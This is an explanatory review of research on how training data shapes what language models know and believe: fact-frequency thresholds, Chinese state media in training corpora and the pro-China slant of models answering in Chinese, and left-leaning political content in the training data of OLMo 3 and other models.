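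The result supports the idea that larger models know rarer facts. It doesn't show that accuracy jumps suddenly at a certain level of popularity, because the procedure would find a threshold even if accuracy rose gradually. The relationship is also loose. When the researchers fitted one line to 30 models and used it to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion weights, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

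### Fewer facts, or shorter ones

Raising a source's share to help the model learn its facts leaves less room for other training data. In the 410M experiments, a 30% share lowered the average score on five general tests by 2.1 points, more than Gu and colleagues considered acceptable, and the model still learned almost no biographies. Under the formula, another option is to keep the share fixed and increase p, the frequency of each fact within the source.

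Discarding part of a source and repeating the rest more often can help a model learn more of the source's facts. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the 410M model recalled 0.4% of the facts after training on all 1.28 million biographies. After training on a random quarter of them, it recalled 23.5% of the facts in the full set, or nearly everything it had been shown. Keeping 56% of the biographies raised recall to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% lowered it to 1.2%.

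That cliff is consistent with the formula, in which the critical ratio rises in proportion to the number of facts. If a ratio of 20% is enough for between 720,000 and 800,000 biographies, then all 1.28 million should need a ratio of about 30%. In the earlier experiment, the 410M model began to learn them at a ratio between 30% and 40%.

The other remedy is to add very short versions of the facts. The researchers took the opening paragraphs of 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies, plus ten paraphrases of each, and continued pretraining a 410M Pythia model with this collection mixed in at a ratio of 10%. They then tested whether the model could give each person's year and month of birth. Discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of dates the model learned. So did adding lines that contained only a name, birth date and occupation, in an amount equal to 10% of the original text.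 Raising that to 30% increased the number of dates learned 20-fold.

Both remedies have drawbacks. Subsampling removes some people from the training data, so it suits a source where the number of facts learned matters more than which ones. The short lines helped with a detail that they contained and that was tested. Because the total share stayed fixed, the full paragraphs appeared slightly less often in training, and the model probably learned no more about people's careers.

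Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the harm from junk data without discarding any of it. They put a special token at the start of every useful biography, as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph. In the mixture that was seven eighths junk, this cut the loss of stored knowledge from 20-fold to 2-fold, even though the models had no prior information that the token marked useful text. If this carries over to real corpora, a source's influence depends partly on whether the developer keeps the source's name in the text.

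### Facts that recur across the web

The birthplace of Gracie Tessa Howell, the subject of an invented biography, appears in one source, while Lake Baikal's depth appears in Wikipedia and many other sources. If a fact has frequency p in a source that makes up a share r of the training data, and frequency q in the remaining web text, its overall frequency is r × p + (1 − r) × q. The web mentions alone may take the fact over the threshold for being learned.

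Suppose a model learns only facts that appear at least 10 times per billion tokens. Baikal's depth appears in web text 50 times per billion tokens and an obscure lake's depth twice, and Wikipedia adds one mention of each. With or without Wikipedia, the model learns only Baikal's depth. Giving Wikipedia eight times its share would let the model learn the obscure lake's depth too.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how often real facts appeared in training data, regardless of source. Their software identified the people, places and things in each training document. For a question about Dante's birthplace, it counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. This was a rough measure, since only about 60% of a sample of such documents contained relevant information. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights,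 correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with 10,000. People who had the relevant text to read did best on the rarer questions, so those questions were not simply harder.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, once on a cleaned web corpus and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. It changed little on questions with few, most of which the original model had already got wrong. This is a better test of whether models learn facts from documents than removing the Pile's Wikipedia section, because it removed copies of a fact wherever the software found them, though it shows less about Wikipedia in particular.

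Their counts also show how much sources overlap. Across a set of quiz questions, the number of relevant documents in Wikipedia had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 with the number in each of four larger corpora. Facts that appear often in Wikipedia usually appear often elsewhere too, so Wikipedia adds the most mentions of the facts that a model least needs help learning.

Accuracy in this study rose gradually, which is consistent with a threshold for each fact, because real facts vary in frequency and difficulty and so cross their thresholds at different points. Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be less visible in mixed sources such as Wikipedia. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* applies the same idea to whole domains, where a model learns the common skills up to some cut-off and does not learn the rarer ones. If a source has a small share of the training data, a model may therefore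 miss only the rarer part of that source.

Later studies mostly confirm that frequency matters. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same link between frequency and accuracy in Pythia 12B and other models with public training data. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked models for academic references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 models with known sizes, model size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in the references' quality, which followed a smooth S-shaped curve. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found something closer to a threshold, with recall of a paper's details beginning to improve at about 90 citations and becoming nearly perfect above 1,248. However, *LMEnt* (2025), which used more accurate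 counts, found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot, and that accuracy was higher when the training text named both parts of a fact explicitly.

A real source can also be useful at a much lower share than the invented biographies needed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixed a collection of music texts into pretraining. In training runs of 200 billion tokens, a share of 2–5% gave the best predictions of unseen music text. A share of 10% led to overfitting, in which a model fits the repeated text too closely and does worse on new text. But better predictions can come from learning vocabulary and style, so this experiment does not show that the models learned the rare facts.

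In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Results from newer models suggest that this was far too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The sample may favour facts that are easy to find online, because the researchers used web searches to discard ambiguous questions.

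In these models, rarity mainly affects recall. Popular facts were only a few percentage points more likely than rare ones to be stored, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When the models answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of all the facts under varied questions, including reversed ones that gave the original answer and asked for the subject. Reasoning first let them recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

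## Chinese state media in training data and in answers

A source's stance is harder to trace in a model's answers than a fact such as someone's birthplace, because many writers may share the stance and a model can express it in new words. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of whether the Chinese government's control of the media affects how American companies' models answer questions about China.

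Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's and Anthropic's training data or retrain their models without Chinese state media, so the researchers looked for state text in a public corpus, tested whether commercial models could complete official phrases, and trained a small open model on state news to see how its answers changed. They then compared commercial models' answers in different languages, using their own questions, real users' questions and questions about 37 other countries. They accept that each result could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

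### State text in a public web corpus

The Chinese government writes some news articles and directs newspapers to print them. In earlier work, several of the same researchers identified 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably came from these government texts. For the new study they added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both collections "state-coordinated".

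They searched for this text in CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. For each web page and each article, a program listed every run of five consecutive words. It then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 0 if they have no runs in common and 1 if they are identical. When no run occurs twice in the same text, the formula is

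similarity = shared runs / √(runs in the page × runs in the article)

A page with 400 runs and an article with 100 would score 0.2 if they shared 40. The researchers counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs showed copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

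By this test, 1.64% of the Chinese documents, or about 3.1 million, contained state-coordinated text. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. A model trained on CulturaX would therefore be exposed to official wording far more often in Chinese text about politics than in Chinese text as a whole.

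The paper also reports that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's website by about 41 to 1. That ratio overstates the gap, because it counts state text wherever it occurs but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for the text of 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles in the same way, they matched 0.13% of the corpus. By this measure, state-coordinated text appears in about 12 times as many documents as Wikipedia text.

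Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or Chinese news site, compared with 8% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. The list of such sites was incomplete, so the true share is probably higher. The ten sites with the most matches included those of the Xinhua news agency and the central government, but also those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction.

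State text can reach such pages when websites copy all or part of an article, or when people use standard official phrases in their own writing. Waight and colleagues think the second is more common, and most of the matching pages were not reprints. A developer who removed every official site from a crawl would therefore leave most of the matches in place. But a match does not necessarily mean that a page is propaganda, because a company could produce one by repeating Party slogans throughout its annual report.

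The count also misses a lot of state text. Government and court websites supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents, but the matches from all known government and news sites come to only about 0.2%, so most government pages did not match. The match rate was higher when the researchers used 7.2 million Xinhua articles and transcripts of state television's evening news instead. State media are much more prominent in some languages, making up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

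### Completing official phrases

Commercial developers may filter their data differently from the creators of CulturaX, so the researchers tested commercial models for memorisation to find out whether they had trained on state text. The researchers used a regression to select 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from the rest of CulturaX, and another 1,000 that were typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the original. A continuation counted as memorised if turning it into the original took fewer single-character changes than 40% of the length of the longer of the two.

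Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. With a stricter limit of 20%, the rate for state phrases roughly halved. One of the state phrases begins with Xi Jinping's thought and continues with the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds".

A model might complete a slogan correctly just because few other words could follow. To check, the researchers counted the different ways each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. The ordinary phrases, which include websites' statements that they don't endorse articles they have republished, were more predictable. Only one continuation occurred for 44% of the ordinary openings, compared with 6% of the state ones, so predictability does not seem to explain the result.

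Slogans appear in so many places that completing one reveals little about which documents a model trained on, but longer passages are better evidence. The researchers took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences from each and gave five models the first half. At least one model reproduced the second half of 37 passages, less than 1% of the total. One passage reported an interest-rate cut in May 2015. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus completed it in nearly the original wording, including the new rates of 5.1% and 2.25%.

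Models memorise only a small part of their training text, so even a few long passages are good evidence that these models trained on copies of the articles. But the test cannot show how much state text the training data contained or whether that text affected the models' answers to political questions.

### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

To test for an effect on answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights. It had trained on very little Chinese text, and so probably on almost no Chinese state media. They made three versions, each trained on a different collection:

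- scripted news articles;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with none that resembled state-coordinated text.

The researchers trained each version on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, saving a copy after every 6,400 examples. To reduce computation, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 6,706 instructions and responses, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions.

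Finally, they asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original Llama 2 and chose the one more favourable to China. The original had received the same fine-tuning but no extra Chinese text. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o should choose each model's answer about 50% of the time.

After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the new model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of the comparisons. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The other newspaper articles were also Chinese, came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects, so these features can't easily explain the extra effect of the scripts. However, the articles were matched only roughly, by topics as broad as local politics or business and finance, so the scripted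 ones may still have covered more flattering events.

The paper illustrates the difference with answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?", here in summary.

| Version of Llama 2 | Answer |
|---|---|
| No extra pretraining | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
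| Scripted news | No, a socialist democracy |

Other questions did not produce such a clear order. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the version trained on ordinary web pages simply answered yes. The version trained on other state-controlled news also answered yes, but added that the government may influence the results.

A win rate measures how often one answer is more favourable, but not by how much. When the researchers had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, scripted news again had the largest effect. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model. Translating the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese weakened the effect, which suggests that post-training in a language can offset some of what a model learned from pretraining text in that language.

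The effect also appeared in other languages. It was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese used in the training articles. It was smaller in Korean, which shares fewer, and smaller still in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. English answers also became somewhat more favourable. If commercial models learn from state media in a similar way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

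The experiment is a poor guide to the size of any effect in commercial models. Llama 2 trained on the scripted articles alone, after all its other pretraining text, and the text a model trains on last tends to affect it most. Commercial developers mix state media with all their other text, and its share of the mix could be too small to pass the kind of threshold that Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies.

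But state media repeat the same claims in thousands of articles, which might make up for their small share of the training data. Waight and colleagues similarly expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mainly in its own country.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

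The researchers next asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, 70 about China and 191 about other countries. The questions included whether a leader was a dictator and whether a parliament represented the people. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in a single language. Nine assistants, who did not know the original language of each answer, then chose the one more favourable to the subject of the question.

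For China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for other countries, which is close to chance. The researchers registered the design in advance. The 52.8% figure averages over questions where the assistants tended to favour the Chinese version and others where they tended to favour the English version.

A larger test put 828 questions about six countries to four commercial models, with a language model judging the answers in place of the assistants. The table shows how often the judge rated the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China.

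| Model | Chinese version more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The gap was wider for each company's more capable model. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Answers about the United States and Britain were not clearly more favourable in either language. Chinese state media often defend other authoritarian governments, which would explain the results for Russia and North Korea, but so would similar views among Chinese writers in general.

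These differences are separate from the slant of models built under Chinese regulation. When the researchers compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions.

Researchers' questions may differ from those users ask, so the team also used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. They estimated that 1.7% of its Chinese-language conversations began with a request about Chinese politics. About half of these requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or work document, and 30% were for information or an opinion.

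The team then tested 822 WildChat requests and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again tended to be more favourable in Chinese. This makes it more likely that the difference affects real users, but does not help identify the cause. A model might, for example, treat a school essay requested in Chinese as one meant for a Chinese teacher, and write it accordingly.

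### Using a model as the judge

A model judged the answers in every comparison except the test with nine assistants. GPT-4o judged answers from OpenAI's models, and Claude 3 Opus judged those from Anthropic's. The judge received two answers in the same language and decided which reflected more positively on the country. It judged each pair twice, once in each language, and the researchers averaged the results.

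Using GPT-4o as the judge makes it practical to compare thousands of answers in dozens of languages, but it may have the slant that the researchers are trying to measure. If it learned to treat official Chinese phrases as neutral, it might not identify an answer containing them as flattering. It was also judging its own answers. Because the judge has to pick a winner, a trivial difference that recurs across many questions can look important. Translation may soften an answer's tone, or leave awkward phrasing that reveals which answer was translated.

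The researchers checked for several of these problems. In the six-country test, three assistants labelled a random sample of pairs, and the researchers used their majority choices to estimate and correct the judge's errors. The corrected results were similar. In the later 37-country test, using GPT-4o to judge the Claude models' answers also made little difference, but the Claude results were somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the country's own language instead of English. The correction based on human labels covered only the six-country test, so there is less reason to trust the judge in languages such as Turkmen or Tajik.

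### Whether Chinese writing in general explains the difference

Chinese writers may be more favourable to China than English-speaking writers are, without direction from the state. A model trained on their blogs and forum posts would then be more favourable to China when answering in Chinese than in English.

The Llama 2 experiment suggests that this is part of the explanation, because even ordinary Chinese web pages made the answers more favourable. It is probably not the whole explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect than either those pages or other state-controlled news. The experiment cannot fully separate the state's influence from public opinion. The researchers removed pages that shared wording with state-coordinated text, but the remaining pages were still written under censorship, so some of their effect may come from the absence of criticism.

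The questions about other countries rule out the possibility that models are more positive about everything when answering in Chinese. Ordinary patriotism could still explain the results, because it would also affect only the answers about China and perhaps its allies.

Differences in post-training could matter too. Developers may have done more to discourage one-sided political answers in English than in Chinese, and the Llama 2 experiment showed that the language of fine-tuning affects the result. None of the six studies varied the post-training of a commercial model, so they can neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

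### Press freedom in 37 countries

If patriotism were the main cause, models should be more favourable to most countries in those countries' own languages. If state control of the media were the cause, this should happen mainly where the press is less free. To test this, the researchers chose 37 countries that each have a national language with at least 70% of its speakers living there, which limits the influence of other countries' media on text in that language. They asked two GPT and two Claude models 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, in English and in the national language. They measured press freedom with an index from Reporters Without Borders, a campaign group.

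Models tended to be more favourable to a country in its own language if its press was less free. The group with the least press freedom included Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Vietnam. For countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the GPT models tended to be slightly less favourable in the national language. Patriotism alone would not explain why the effect varies with press freedom.

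The link largely disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so a generally more positive tone in some languages does not explain it. It remained when they used other measures of press freedom and when they compared the national languages with Spanish instead of English. When they used Chinese as the comparison, it held for three of the four models. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which often avoided judging politicians.

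This is still a correlation across only 37 countries, however many questions the researchers asked about each. The six with the freest press are all Nordic or Baltic, and they differ from Turkmenistan or Pakistan in many other ways, including wealth and the amount of text online. The researchers left out languages that GPT-4o translated badly, but its skill in the remaining languages may still have varied. The test also can't separate the effects of pro-government articles and censorship. Where the press is free, newspapers compete for readers who often prefer negative news, so some of the pattern may come from free media being more critical.

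A smaller study examined official text with no obvious political slant. The researchers collected childhood vaccination schedules from 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive a given dose. The models most often gave the age in the American schedule, and did so between 51% and 69% of the time even where the country's official advice was different. They were more likely to give the country's own recommendation if most speakers of its language lived there. Official text in a language used mainly in one country seems to influence answers, but American text often influences them more.

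### Limits, newer models and criticism

Waight and colleagues identify two main limits. Their collections contain only part of the text that the Chinese state influences. They also cannot estimate how much of the difference between Chinese and English answers comes from state media, because they cannot compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that never trained on it. They note that companies could remove the difference, for example by translating every question into English before answering it. State media could then still influence the answers, but comparing languages would no longer reveal it.

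The main tests of commercial models ran between November 2023 and February 2025, so the models are now old. The researchers report that, with the newest models available at publication in May 2026, they replicated the phrase-completion results, the difference between Chinese and English, and the link with press freedom. These results show that the pattern has lasted, but they add little evidence about its cause because the researchers did not repeat the training experiment on the newer models.

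The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs* objects that the paper's criteria for Chinese propaganda apply equally well to American national narratives in English-language sources. This is a fair criticism of using English as the comparison, because a gap between answers in two languages doesn't show which is closer to the truth. English text may be unduly critical of China or too generous to the United States. The objection is weaker against the Llama 2 experiment, which compared three collections of Chinese text. It is also compatible with the paper's broader argument that any institution able to publish enough consistent text could influence a model.

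## Political leaning in the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia

Many studies have found that chatbots give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the training text leans the same way.

The study uses three models whose training data is public and does not overlap: the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and Falcon 2 on RefinedWeb, a corpus of filtered web pages. OLMo 3 is the most informative because the Allen Institute also published its mid-training and post-training data, along with copies of the model from each stage.

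### Sorting documents into left, right and neutral

The researchers drew a random sample of about 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model gave a political label, the researchers used that label. If one labelled the document left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's label. The neutral group included centrist essays and text with no political content.

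On 2,923 American news articles that people had rated, this method correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. It also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral ones. It did better on 145 political documents from an OLMo corpus, correctly identifying 81% of the left-leaning and 89% of the right-leaning ones.

| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio of left to right |
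|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, and preference training uses pairs of better and worse responses. Politically engaged documents made up about 2.5% of the data for these two stages, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining and mid-training corpora, but the political documents in these two stages were much more one-sided.

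Ceron and colleagues think the true imbalance may be larger, because the method missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. It could also be smaller, because the test on OLMo documents included no neutral ones, which make up about 94% of the pretraining sample. If the method wrongly labelled 2% of neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would make up about half of the left-leaning total. The prompt also listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name.

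Safety training may explain some of the imbalance in the post-training data. Common topics there have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect", alongside "assistant" and "request". These keywords probably come from examples of a chatbot declining to write something offensive, which a classifier could easily label as left-leaning.

The researchers also checked the imbalance using web addresses. Of the OLMo 3 pretraining documents they matched to popular American news sites, 85% came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on their list counted as left-leaning, and the check was not fully independent because it covered only documents that the language models had already labelled left or right.

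### Scoring stances in documents and answers

The researchers scored both the training data and the models on eight policy issues to compare them. Support for a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy or a liberal society counts as left-leaning, while support for free markets, law and order, limits on migration or restraint in public spending counts as right-leaning.

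For each issue, another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled documents as supporting the policy, opposing it or neutral. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, then

stance in the data = (S − O) / (S + O)

In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. The labels matched human labels fairly well on a test set of 200 documents, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1.

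To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters to parties. One statement is about making childcare free for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negated one and one with the opposite meaning, and combined each wording with 12 different instructions. They then collected 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. The score for an issue is

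stance in the model = average of a × r over the issue's statements

Here r ranges from −1 (the model always disagrees with a statement) to 1 (it always agrees), and a is 1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The varied wordings guard against models that agree with everything, because a model that agrees equally often with a statement and its opposite scores near zero.

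The training data leaned left on all eight issues, and the models did on most of them. Pythia, the main exception, slightly favoured limits on migration and gave so many invalid answers that its scores on four issues were not clearly different from zero.

Across the eight issues, the correlation between the OLMo 3 base model and its pretraining corpus was 0.92. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, though Pythia's was not statistically significant. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of seven such comparisons, five of which involve OLMo 3 at different stages.

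### What a correlation across eight issues can show

Much of this correlation comes from the way the researchers defined the issues. Any corpus or model that leans left on all eight issues will have positive scores on the same four and negative scores on the other four. If the strength of the leaning varied evenly between 0.1 and 0.6 in both a corpus and a model, but the two strengths were unrelated, the correlation would still be about 0.85. A correlation of 0.88 is therefore mainly evidence that the data and the models both lean left, and is little help in judging whether a model leans furthest on the issues where its data does. Law and order had the weakest stance in most of the datasets and most of the models, which is some evidence that it does, but this is only one issue.

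The corpora are also too similar to show that a model reflects its own training data in particular. The average correlation between the pretraining and mid-training corpora was 0.96. OLMo 3's pretraining corpus had a correlation of 0.956 with RefinedWeb and 0.92 with the OLMo 3 base model. These two correlations imply that the base model's correlation with RefinedWeb must be at least 0.76, even though OLMo 3 did not train on RefinedWeb. That is higher than Pythia's correlation with its own corpus.

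Like the judge in Waight and colleagues' study, the classifiers may also share the political leaning the researchers are trying to measure. The human labels limit this problem, but they cover only a few hundred documents from the training corpora.

An earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025), had more points to compare because it used 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. The researchers searched five corpora for relevant documents and had a language model score each document's support for the court's decision. The answers of eight post-trained models aligned strongly with the corpora but not with public opinion in surveys. However, only the two OLMo models had trained on exactly the corpus the researchers searched.

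### OLMo 3 before and after post-training

The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, though its scores were weaker, and two of them were not clearly different from zero. Post-training strengthened the stances without reversing any. Compared with the pretraining corpora, the supervised fine-tuning data had a significantly stronger stance on five of the eight issues, and the preference data on three. The correlation between the data's stances and the model's rose from about 0.92 in the base model to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 0.93 after preference training.

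Ceron and colleagues take the small size of these changes as a sign that pretraining had already established the match between data and model. But a correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, so it would be the same if every score in the base model were a tenth as large. Pretraining could therefore set the direction of a model's opinions while post-training supplies most of their strength.

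The base model's weak scores are also hard to interpret. Base models follow instructions poorly, so one with a definite leaning might still answer many questions almost at random. Supervised fine-tuning may have strengthened the leaning, or it may only have taught the model to answer consistently.

### Experiments that change the data

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They further pretrained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then gave each model the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to produce a social and an economic score between −10 and 10, with lower scores further left.

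The models generally moved towards the politics of their new text. The largest highlighted shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller, and training for longer on more partisan text did not produce extreme models. The new text also affected other tasks. Versions of RoBERTa trained on left-leaning text were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning media than from left-leaning media, and those trained on right-leaning text did the opposite.

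In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model. Both collections covered the same 52,304 articles, which held the subject matter constant. Each model then debated simulated users with different politics, and other language models judged how often it accepted a user's argument.

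After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-weight model accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' arguments. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted left-wing users' arguments 1.2 points less often. In the 32-billion-weight model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. These gaps are adjusted for the position each user defended, so they don't only reflect whether the model agreed with that position.

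This experiment is much better evidence of cause than a correlation, because only the source of the text changed. But the models were trained on the new text last, as in the Llama 2 experiment with Chinese state news, so its effect may be unusually large. It shows that training text can change a model's political behaviour, but it doesn't show that pretraining text caused the leaning the models started with.

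### The case for post-training

The best evidence for the competing view comes from comparing models before and after post-training. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave policy questions from a large survey of American voters to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. On their scale for the 2022 survey, people who called themselves strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about 4.2. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored near the centre, and the base version of Llama scored −1.73. After post-training, all three scored about −2.75, close to the strong Democrats. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces most of the political leaning or greatly amplifies it.

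These base models had central scores because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, not because each answer was moderate. The researchers excluded a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. The other three usually gave the same answer in either order, so they were not just choosing by position. The results are compatible with those for OLMo 3, whose base model also had weaker stances than the finished assistant.

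Fine-tuning data can make a large difference to a model's political stances even when developers did not select it for its politics. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two popular datasets. WildChat, which contains real conversations, made answers about immigration more neutral, while Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, made them more supportive. Much of the change came early in training. Preference training on standard datasets then changed little, because the better and worse responses in each pair usually expressed similar views. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite sides, one common method of preference training changed the models' stances considerably.

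Post-training can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and varied the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100%. When the models answered directly, their answers were more one-sided than the data. Reasoning before answering mostly removed this exaggeration. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers matching the Democratic side after fine-tuning ranged from 0% to 99%. Fine-tuning had a smaller effect on questions that the training data did not cover.

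All of that training data consisted of opinion questions, whereas political documents make up less than 3% of OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. But about 86% of those documents lean left, so even modest amplification of that lean could matter. Fine-tuning on non-political data can also change political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that training models to favour particular sports teams changed their political answers, though in no clear partisan direction. The models may have learned to express opinions, or they may have become less coherent.

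Some of the left lean may come from the questionnaires. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences to complete. The base version's completions were sometimes left-leaning and sometimes right-leaning, describing abortion access as "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All as "a disaster for the American people". The post-trained version gave balanced answers to the political prompts. A questionnaire that allows only agreement or disagreement rules out such answers, so it may reveal a leaning that users would rarely see in open-ended conversation. This criticism applies to the scores from Ceron and colleagues and to those from Aldahoul and colleagues.

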